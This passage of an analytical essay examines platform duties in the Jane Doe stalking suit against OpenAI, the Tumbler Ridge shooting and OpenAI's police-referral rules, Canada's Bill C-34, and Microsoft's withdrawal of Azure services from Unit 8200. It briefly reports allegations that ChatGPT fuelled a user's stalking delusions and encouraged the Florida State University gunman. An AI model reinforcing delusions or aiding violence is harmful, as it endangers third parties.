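Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the email of 14 November, in which an OpenAI support worker thanked Doe for a detailed report. Perhaps the company meant that its lawyers first heard of the case in April. If so, her notice had gone to the safety team's published address but had not reached anyone who would act on it.

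Doe asked for more than a suspension. Doe's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) sought a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can make before hearing the case in full. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* also reports her lawyers' statement that OpenAI refused everything except the suspension, although their own application credits it with a little more. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn granted part of what she wanted:

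| Doe's request | OpenAI's position before the hearing, according to her lawyers | Reported order |
|---|---|---|
| Block the man from ChatGPT and other OpenAI products | Agreed to suspend his account, pending a full review | Suspension continues until 6 May |
| Make sure he has no new accounts | Agreed to take some steps | None reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to get back in | No commitment | None reported |
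| Warn other possible victims and the police if the chats reveal a threat | No commitment | None reported |
| Preserve his chats and give them to Doe | Did not agree to hand them over | Copies to her lawyers by 17 April |

The court was due to decide on 6 May whether to issue a longer injunction. There seems to be no published account of what it decided or has done since.

The chats were probably more useful to Doe than the suspension, which the man could get around by using another chatbot. They might reveal what he was planning, whom else he had named and whether ChatGPT had encouraged him. They were also her most intrusive request, since they could contain anything he had told ChatGPT about his health or his children.

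OpenAI's rules for requests for user data in civil cases are dated 24 April, a week after Kahn's deadline (OpenAI, 2026). The company promises to notify users before it discloses their data, where that is legally possible and appropriate. It does not accept these requests through customer support, and it may object if a litigant has not first tried to get the data from the opposing party. A victim can report a user by email but normally has to go through a court to see the evidence.

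Her request for an alert whenever he tried to log in is harder to assess. An alert might have warned her that he was becoming active again, but it would also have made OpenAI report one private person's login attempts to another, which is uncomfortable when the company cannot easily tell which of them is dangerous. Telling the police would carry less risk of giving the information to the wrong person.

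### Does negligent entrustment fit a chatbot?

Doe's first legal claim is negligent entrustment. A person is liable for this if he gives something to someone he knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and that person then hurts somebody with it. The usual example is lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. If the friend crashes and hurts somebody, both the friend and the lender are to blame.

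An AI provider supplies its service each time a user logs in and can stop at any moment, whereas someone who lends a car decides once and may be unable to take it back in time. In one way this strengthens the claim, because the provider is responsible for what it learns after the user signs up as well as for what it knew at the start. OpenAI's decision to restore the account on 29 August also closely resembles giving a borrower back the keys.

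But for entrustment, what OpenAI knew has to relate to the kind of harm the man did. A flag for mass casualty weapons, even a correct one, gave no warning that he would send fake psychological reports to a woman's clients. The link to her report in his emails was a better warning, if staff saw it. Her notice in November was the best warning, because it named the user and the victim and described what he was doing. The case for entrustment is therefore much stronger from 14 November than from August.

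ChatGPT's part in the harm is harder to see after Doe's notice. Many of the reports had already gone out, and the later incidents she gives dates for are mostly calls and messages the man could have made without ChatGPT. Robert Tauler, another outside lawyer, told the Daily Journal that causation was "very attenuated". The chats could counter his point if they show that the man kept producing reports after her notice, as she alleges.

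The doctrine also developed around physical things, such as cars and guns, that cause physical injuries. Doe is suing over access to a service that generates text, and the injuries she claims are mainly distress and damage to her reputation and business. A court could extend the doctrine to her case, but it would have to explain why a chatbot subscription is more like a borrowed car than a phone line. Perhaps for this reason, Doe's lawyers relied on ordinary negligence when they sought the emergency order, arguing that OpenAI had exposed her to an unreasonable risk from another person's foreseeable conduct.

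OpenAI's terms reserve the right to close accounts, but that right alone would not establish a duty to close this one. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, has found this type of clause on 280 platforms. If reserving the right to act created a duty to act, all of those companies would owe a duty to every stranger their users might hurt.

A broad duty could also backfire, because a provider that became liable as soon as it received a complaint might ban anyone accused or make complaints difficult to send. A duty that began only with a specific, checkable report about a named user would avoid some of these problems. Doe's notice would probably qualify, and it would also deprive OpenAI of the defence it has raised over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not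 have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone.

### A man who was not in court

Doe sued OpenAI, not her former boyfriend, and he had no part in the hearing, although he was the only person whose access Kahn restricted. Her lawyers told the court that blocking a single account would not burden OpenAI. Volokh objected that they had not discussed how it would burden the user.

OpenAI did raise the point, relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks open to children. Lester Packingham had broken that law by posting on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Court accepted that a state could forbid an offender to contact children online, but held that this law also blocked far too much lawful speech. OpenAI similarly argued that stopping the man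 from using ChatGPT for any purpose would be much too broad, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, which cites an account of the hearing by Volokh's research assistant.

Although OpenAI had already suspended the user itself, Volokh thinks it matters who makes that decision, because the First Amendment limits a court's order but not a company's own choice. He asks whether a court could also order Google to close the Gmail account of someone who had used it for crime.

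Kahn's order was far milder than North Carolina's law. It affected one man for about three weeks, after an arrest and a finding that he was seriously ill. He could still use Claude or Gemini, but that alone does not justify the order, since Packingham could have used other websites too. The order also kept the man from harmless uses, such as asking about his health or drafting a letter to his lawyer.

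A judge could instead have ordered OpenAI to stop the account from generating anything about Doe or her family. The man might have got around this by using a nickname, and the order would not have addressed the delusions. But it would have dealt with the reports, which are the harm most clearly traceable to ChatGPT, and it would have been easier to defend under *Packingham*.

The lack of a hearing seems the more serious problem. Volokh accepts that a court can limit the speech of someone it has jailed or committed, and that an emergency order of this kind may be justifiable. But he doubts that a judge can impose such limits in a separate case without hearing from the person affected. The man's illness makes this harder to fix, because someone unfit to stand trial may need a lawyer or guardian to answer a civil claim for him.

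Doe could ask for a court order against the man, and she had already obtained an emergency protective order. He could contest such an order, and it could forbid him to harass her with any chatbot or by other means. But it would work only if he obeyed it, whereas OpenAI could close his account without his cooperation. If OpenAI had done so in November, after reading the chats and asking for his side, no judge would have needed to decide whether he could use ChatGPT.

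## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a banned account and no call to the police

Jane Doe had to report her stalker to OpenAI, but the company found another dangerous user itself in June 2025, two months before it banned and reinstated the stalker. Its software flagged the account of a teenager in Canada, and after staff reviewed the account, the company banned her but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

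### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. After an automated system flagged the account, human reviewers decided that it had broken OpenAI's rules, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral to the police.

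O'Leary did not describe the chats, so her letter does not show how close the decision was. But the threshold would have been a problem whatever Van Rootselaar had written, because the attack was eight months away and even a reviewer who foresaw it could have concluded that it was not imminent.

There are good reasons to require imminence. Many people write about violence when they are angry, and very few of them go on to kill anyone. Police can act to prevent an attack planned for tomorrow, but a vague warning about next year may give them no legal grounds to do more than visit the person. However, OpenAI used imminence to decide whether to tell the police about the account at all, so they had no chance to compare it with anything they already knew.

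In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby had earlier said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. He may be right, but a call in June would have helped only if the police had acted on it and their action had still had an effect the following February.

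### The second account

Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary admitted that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. O'Leary promised that the company would better detect people who evade bans, giving priority to those who pose the highest risk.

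A provider can look for banned users who return by comparing payment cards, phone numbers, devices or writing styles. A determined user can change most of these. An identity check would be harder to evade, but the provider would have to collect documents from hundreds of millions of people to stop a small number of them.

Bans are therefore a weak response to someone who may be planning to kill, because a provider can usually recognise only the account, while the police can look for the person. A ban without a referral may even make the danger harder to see, since the user learns that someone has noticed her, and her next account starts without the history that alarmed the reviewers.

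### How a chat now reaches the police

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible with advice from experts on mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers now recognise that someone may be about to commit violence even if they have not told ChatGPT the target, means or timing. Under these criteria, she said, OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

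O'Leary dated the work with the experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. If it did, it could have reviewed accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have found Van Rootselaar's in time. O'Leary's commitments include direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks on how sensitive the automated detection should be, but not a review of old bans.

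OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current procedure:

1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of blocked terms.
2. A trained reviewer examines a flagged chat, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
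3. If the user has committed an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, along with any others the user has. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious harm outside the service, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this for a small subset of cases.
5. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

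OpenAI still requires danger to be "imminent", but it now gives reviewers more freedom to infer imminence from incomplete evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would now refer the June account, because a referral in June would have correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as imminent. It would be more honest to drop imminence as a requirement and treat it as one sign of urgency among others.

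OpenAI does not publish the structured criteria. Publishing them could help a would-be attacker avoid detection, but secrecy means that ordinary users cannot tell what might get them reported to the police, and outsiders cannot check whether reviewers treat similar cases alike.

Most bans for violence still involve only OpenAI and the user. The company has added some measures short of calling the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Van Rootselaar may still have been a minor in June 2025, but OpenAI did not offer such alerts then. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that it might pause an account after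 several such chats.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little over two a day. It said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the announcement left out:

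- which countries and agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned threats to a particular person
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how many referrals OpenAI had made in earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations the cases came from

Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell how much difference the looser criteria made. The number also doesn't measure how often the police found the user harmless, which matters most for judging whether OpenAI's threshold is now too low.

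According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about possible violence at nearly three times the rate at which governments ask for content, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and a referral need not contain a whole chat. The rules that require police to justify a request to a company do not apply when the company decides to contact the police.

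OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, numbers of bans or any other specific figure. A useful report would at least describe what the police found when they followed up on the company's referrals.

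### A farmer in Brazil

To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to a Florida television report about a cyberstalking case and a news story about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Rijo's account of the farmer's case comes from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

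The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The missing replies could matter a great deal, because investigators who see only a man's side of the conversation cannot tell whether he described a killing in answer to a chatbot that offered to write a crime story with him or while ignoring one that had repeatedly told him to get help. But if he wrote about killing his real son, ChatGPT's replies would not necessarily make that harmless, and OpenAI could hardly have waited to find out whether he meant it.

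An arrest is weak evidence that a plot existed, because it may show only that the police believed OpenAI. The dates also make this an odd case to cite. If he was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, he was detained around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

The route the information took is also a problem, because OpenAI's assessment of a chat can now lead to someone's detention in a country whose laws and police its reviewers may know little about. That may be acceptable in Brazil, where the farmer has a lawyer and can contest the evidence. It would be far more dangerous in a country that calls its dissidents terrorists, so OpenAI should at least publish the list of countries.

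### When the law requires a warning

American law generally does not require people to warn a stranger about danger from someone else. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

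California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the person, calling the police or taking other steps. State lawmakers later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

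The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which the court thought close enough to justify an exception to protect outsiders. The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar. This part of the ruling helps OpenAI because it means that knowing about a danger does not always create a duty to warn.

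A chatbot provider resembles both the psychologist and the police in *Tarasoff* in some ways. Users confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI has a more exact record of what they say than most therapists keep. But OpenAI has not agreed to treat anyone, and its reviewers, like the officers who saw Poddar, look at a flagged user only briefly to decide whether he is a threat. No profession has established standards for predicting violence from a chat. A court would therefore have to extend *Tarasoff* considerably to cover OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

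The families might do better with another rule of American law, under which a person who takes on the task of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly. OpenAI took on something like this task when it set up reviewers to decide which users to report. But the rule usually requires that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the protection, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have relied on a review they had never heard of.

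OpenAI is already contesting the duty to warn in a federal lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it had no such duty and could not have known his plans, Law360 reports. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

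Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a filing by a woman whose husband died in the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. A free-speech defence suits claims about what ChatGPT told the gunman better than claims that OpenAI failed to call the police. The argument that OpenAI could not have known also fits Florida better than Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had reviewed and banned the account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could still argue that it knew about disturbing chats but did not know that an attack would follow eight months later.

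### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

By the end of the summer, families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits in federal court in northern California. In early September, 30 more plaintiffs joined them, including teachers and students who were at the school. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman. Eby said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

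OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company wrote that the shooting involved the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This is a fair point about evidence, and it suggests OpenAI may argue that other institutions also missed chances to stop Van Rootselaar. But the plaintiffs' main complaint is about a decision by a company based in San Francisco.

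OpenAI also argued that British Columbia's interest in the case far outweighs California's. Three days after Weichel's report, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that the province was suing OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). That choice of court makes it harder for OpenAI to present a Canadian trial as a matter of respect for British Columbia, though it does not settle where the families' cases belong.

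### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) in June. The bill covers social media and chatbots and would create a Digital Safety Commission. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national force, about content suggesting that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person. The section requiring these guidelines would not itself oblige a company to call the police.

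| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | OpenAI tells the police, under its own policy |
| OpenAI since the change | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user gives no target, means or time | OpenAI tells the police, under its own policy |
| *Tarasoff* | A therapist finds, or should have found, that a patient is a serious danger to someone | The therapist has a legal duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim |
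| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Guidelines describe when a company should tell the police |

The bill's wording is much broader than OpenAI's. It sets the threshold at suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence, although the commission could add that in its guidelines.

The bill would also require answers to some of the questions OpenAI left open in October. Chatbot companies above a certain size would have to tell the commission how they decide on referrals, how many they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version of these reports would omit the circumstances and anything else that might harm an investigation, but would normally still include the number of referrals and the agencies that received them.

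*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* is an opinion piece from the Epoch Times, republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group. It argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and disclose more of them to the police. The government can reply that the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

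That reply is incomplete, because another section of the bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intent to kill or seriously injure someone and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a person. The chatbot would need software that interprets what the user writes. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots, so a confession sent privately to a friend on social media would have more protection than the same words typed to ChatGPT.

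The bill is not yet law. The Commons heritage committee was still holding hearings at the start of December, according to *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) by Geist, who testified there. He complains that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations. Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what British Columbia had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

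### What other users lose

OpenAI can find a user like Van Rootselaar only by using software to scan everyone's chats. Most users will never come to a reviewer's attention, but one alarming sentence can lead a stranger to read a much longer conversation, which may mention an illness, an affair or a debt unrelated to violence.

OpenAI promises that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users say the company misled them about privacy. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even if the court rejects that claim, most users probably don't expect a contractor to read their chats. A provider that reads chats for safety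 should say so where people type, as well as in a policy few of them will open.

Users who do understand this may stop asking for help. Justice William Clark raised this objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, fearing that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts if therapists had to report them, which could lead to more violence. The objection may be stronger for a chatbot, because many people confide in one to avoid telling another person. For example, a new mother may have unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby. These thoughts are common and rarely lead to harm, but she may be terrified that somebody will take the child away. If she doesn't mention them, OpenAI could lose the chance to direct her to a doctor.

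OpenAI's referral rule covers harm to others, and the company says it points suicidal users to crisis lines, trusted people or emergency help. That distinction should reassure some people, but someone in distress is unlikely to have read the policy. The number of people who stay silent is also very hard to measure, because a provider has no record of the questions they decided not to ask.

Reporting users to the police could also send officers to innocent people. A novelist might describe a school shooting in the first person, or a boy might boast to a chatbot about revenge he would never take. Someone could also write threats from another person's account, and OpenAI's reviewers would unknowingly assist a form of swatting. Because real attackers are rare, even a good detection system will flag many harmless people. Armed officers at the door are frightening for anyone and can be dangerous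 for a person in a mental health crisis.

### After a reviewer has read the threat

These harms are a strong argument against looking through everyone's chats, but a much weaker one for staying silent after a reviewer has read a serious threat. By the time OpenAI decided not to call the police in June 2025, its software had already scanned Van Rootselaar's chats and its staff had reviewed her account. Not calling the police spared her a further, possibly serious intrusion, but it did not restore the privacy she had lost to OpenAI.

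A provider that has read a threat also cannot claim ignorance the way a phone company can. It may have misjudged the threat, and an honest mistake should not automatically make it liable for a murder. But it decided what to do using information that the victims, the school and the police did not have.

The main objection to a duty based on knowledge is that companies might avoid it by no longer looking for threats. Experience with child sexual abuse material suggests that not all of them would. US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI nevertheless made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The comparison is limited because software can match a known illegal image almost exactly, whereas a threat in a chat needs interpretation. A duty to report threats should therefore apply only after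 a trained person has read the conversation and concluded that the danger is serious.

A referral also need not include a user's whole chat history. OpenAI could have given the police Van Rootselaar's name, the passages that worried its reviewers and enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of them, and withheld the rest unless a court ordered its release. The Brazilian case shows that this context should include the chatbot's replies.

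## Microsoft and Unit 8200: enforcement without reading customer data

OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's chats before banning her. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from part of the Israeli military without looking at any data the military had stored. Microsoft had promised its customers that privacy, so it relied on its own business records and published news reports.

### A million calls an hour

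Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications, much as the National Security Agency does in the United States. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The journalists drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources said it aimed for "a million calls an hour".

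The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. Microsoft says this work concerned cybersecurity and that it did not know about the surveillance. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own AI systems for choosing targets. Three intelligence sources told +972 that the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said the army looked in the archive for "the excuse" to arrest someone when it had no good reason to do so.

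The transcripts and translations were outputs, and using them to plan an air strike would be among the most serious off-platform uses. The archive was on Microsoft's own computers, but the company had promised not to look inside, so it could see little more of the archive than of the strikes.

### Two reviews, two answers

In May 2025, after AP's first reports, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and outside fact-finding. Investigators interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

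The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the report had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions belonging to the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said the investigators had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files, and had found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. He also thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise to customers.

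That explains only part of why the first review failed. The journalists took their storage figures from leaked Microsoft files, so the company could have found the same figures in the spring. The outside sources linked that storage to people's phone calls. Both reviews used much the same kinds of material, so the most likely difference is that the second team knew what to look for. Business records seem far more useful for confirming a specific allegation than for discovering misuse nobody has described.

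The first review may also have interviewed the wrong people. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that Alon Haimovich left as head of Microsoft Israel after headquarters investigated a claim that local managers had not been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment. If the claim is right, interviews with employees were not a reliable substitute for seeing the data.

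### What a storage bill can prove

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage charges | How much the customer stored, where and when | Whether the files are phone calls, drone video or payrolls |
| AI service charges | That the customer bought translation, for example, and how much | Whose words the customer translated, and why |
| Emails and messages | What the customer told Microsoft it wanted | What the customer went on to do |

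According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025. The journalists equated this with about 200 million hours of audio. That is roughly 58 megabytes an hour, about the size of an hour-long music file. Compressed phone calls could take up much less space and video would take up far more, so the data could amount to far more or far fewer hours of recordings. +972 also acknowledges that the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft.

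Storage charges alone therefore could not establish mass surveillance. They became much stronger evidence once witnesses described an archive of phone calls on that platform and in that country. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. It does not say whether or how the ministry replied. Silence would prove little, since an intelligence agency is very unlikely to explain its archives to a foreign company.

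A provider doesn't need the proof a court would need to stop selling a service. If several sources make a specific allegation, records fit it, and the customer offers no innocent explanation, the provider has good reason to stop supplying the services in question. That evidence would not be enough to conclude that a particular call led to a particular death, and Microsoft has not claimed that. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that nobody in the investigation examined what the military had stored or how it used it.

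Reading the files would also have had drawbacks. If the reports are accurate, the archive consists of private conversations recorded without consent, and lawyers sampling it would have eavesdropped on those people again. Every hospital and bank on Azure would also have learned that a newspaper article could lead Microsoft to open their data. For a customer as risky as an intelligence agency, the contract could instead provide for an independent auditor whom both sides trust. The agency might well refuse, but Microsoft would then find that out before selling it anything.

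### The archive had probably gone

The measure came after the unit had reportedly moved its data. JTA, a Jewish news agency, cites the Guardian's finding that as much as 8,000 terabytes of the unit's call data left the Netherlands within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this.

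Microsoft may have helped with the move. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) describes a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to Ireland's data protection regulator. Using screenshots from whistleblowers, the council alleges that the transfer began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded our investigation".

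This is believable, because the investigators had never intended to open the files. But the transfer also took the data away from European regulators, who had not promised to leave the files unopened. The council accuses Microsoft of effectively concealing evidence. The raised limit is weak evidence of that, since a support team could have approved the request as routine. Even so, a request of that size from that customer, on that day, should have reached somebody senior. Microsoft could have left the limit where it was for a few weeks without reading or deleting anything.

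An Israeli security official told AP that the cut-off caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials have an obvious reason to play down the harm, and Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* took the opposite view, that losing the ability to store these calls could harm Israel's security. The official's version is more plausible for the archive itself, which seems to have been moved early. It is less plausible that having to replace the AI services did not affect operations.

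The ministry still had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the surveillance from shifting to one of those. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had dismissed after protests against its Israeli contracts, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said that the vast majority of the contract was intact. Microsoft later went further and investigated other military units' use of its services, according to Globes. Globes also reports that by May 2026 the defence establishment had moved a significant part of its cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry expected to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, on a smaller scale.

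### Refusing when a rival will accept

Amazon and Google hold Israel's main government cloud contract, known as Nimbus. *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, a +972 report republished by Pearls and Irritations, says leaked documents show that the contract forbids both companies from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if Israel violates their terms of service. According to a document quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Israel wanted to prevent the companies from ending sales to a customer they decide is damaging them. Google has said publicly that its standard usage policy applies to Nimbus, but it has not explained how this fits with the reported terms.

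If the leaked terms are genuine and the archive did go to Amazon, Microsoft's decision moved the archive to a supplier with less power to object. In that case, Palestinians whose calls are in the archive gained nothing and may be slightly worse off.

Microsoft still had a reason to refuse, regardless of the result. It would have been storing the recordings itself and taking money for it, and Amazon's willingness to do the same would not make Microsoft any less responsible.

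The practical case depends on how many other suppliers there are. The man with the false demand letter can choose among dozens of models, but only a few companies could have held this archive. If Amazon and Google had also refused, the unit would have had to build the capacity itself. That might only have delayed the unit, since one source told +972 that buying its own servers would have been cheaper than using Azure. In April 2026 the EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus and that Google kept promising answers without taking meaningful action. In May it urged both companies to follow Microsoft's example.

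### A company as a check on a state

Microsoft's decision can also matter as a limit on government power. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, applies the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's idea of "surveillance intermediaries", companies that stand between a state and the people it wants to watch. The usual example is Apple, which went to court rather than help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Unlike Apple, Microsoft was supplying the infrastructure for the surveillance, so it could also switch that infrastructure off.

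Berger thinks somebody outside the security services has to fill this role, because Unit 8200 had a strong incentive to collect more after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023, and courts tend to defer to governments on national security. He is less sure that companies are good at it. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel or Windows.

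The nexus that schools and employers must show gives a partial answer. Storage and translation were direct parts of the reported surveillance, whereas a word processor would contribute little to it. Microsoft seems to have made roughly this distinction, because it disabled particular services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The distinction is harder to apply to a translation service in another unit, which could be supporting surveillance or unrelated work, because Microsoft has chosen not to read customer data to find out.

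Berger also warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if those companies can cut them off. The ministry's move towards Amazon and Google suggests that Israel can instead keep using foreign companies that have signed away the right to withdraw service. Berger recommends clear public policies on what customers may do, which would help both customers and the public. Berger also suggests that American lawmakers consider whether their government should have a say. Government involvement could weaken the check that companies place on security agencies, since a government might press a company to keep serving an ally.

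### After the review

Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. Microsoft's summary from June 2026 still does not name the unit or list the disabled services, and it does not mention the departures in Israel. It announces five changes:

- stricter human rights checks before national security contracts
- a review of how Microsoft oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
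- periodic reviews of its policies and how they apply when a project or a conflict changes
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
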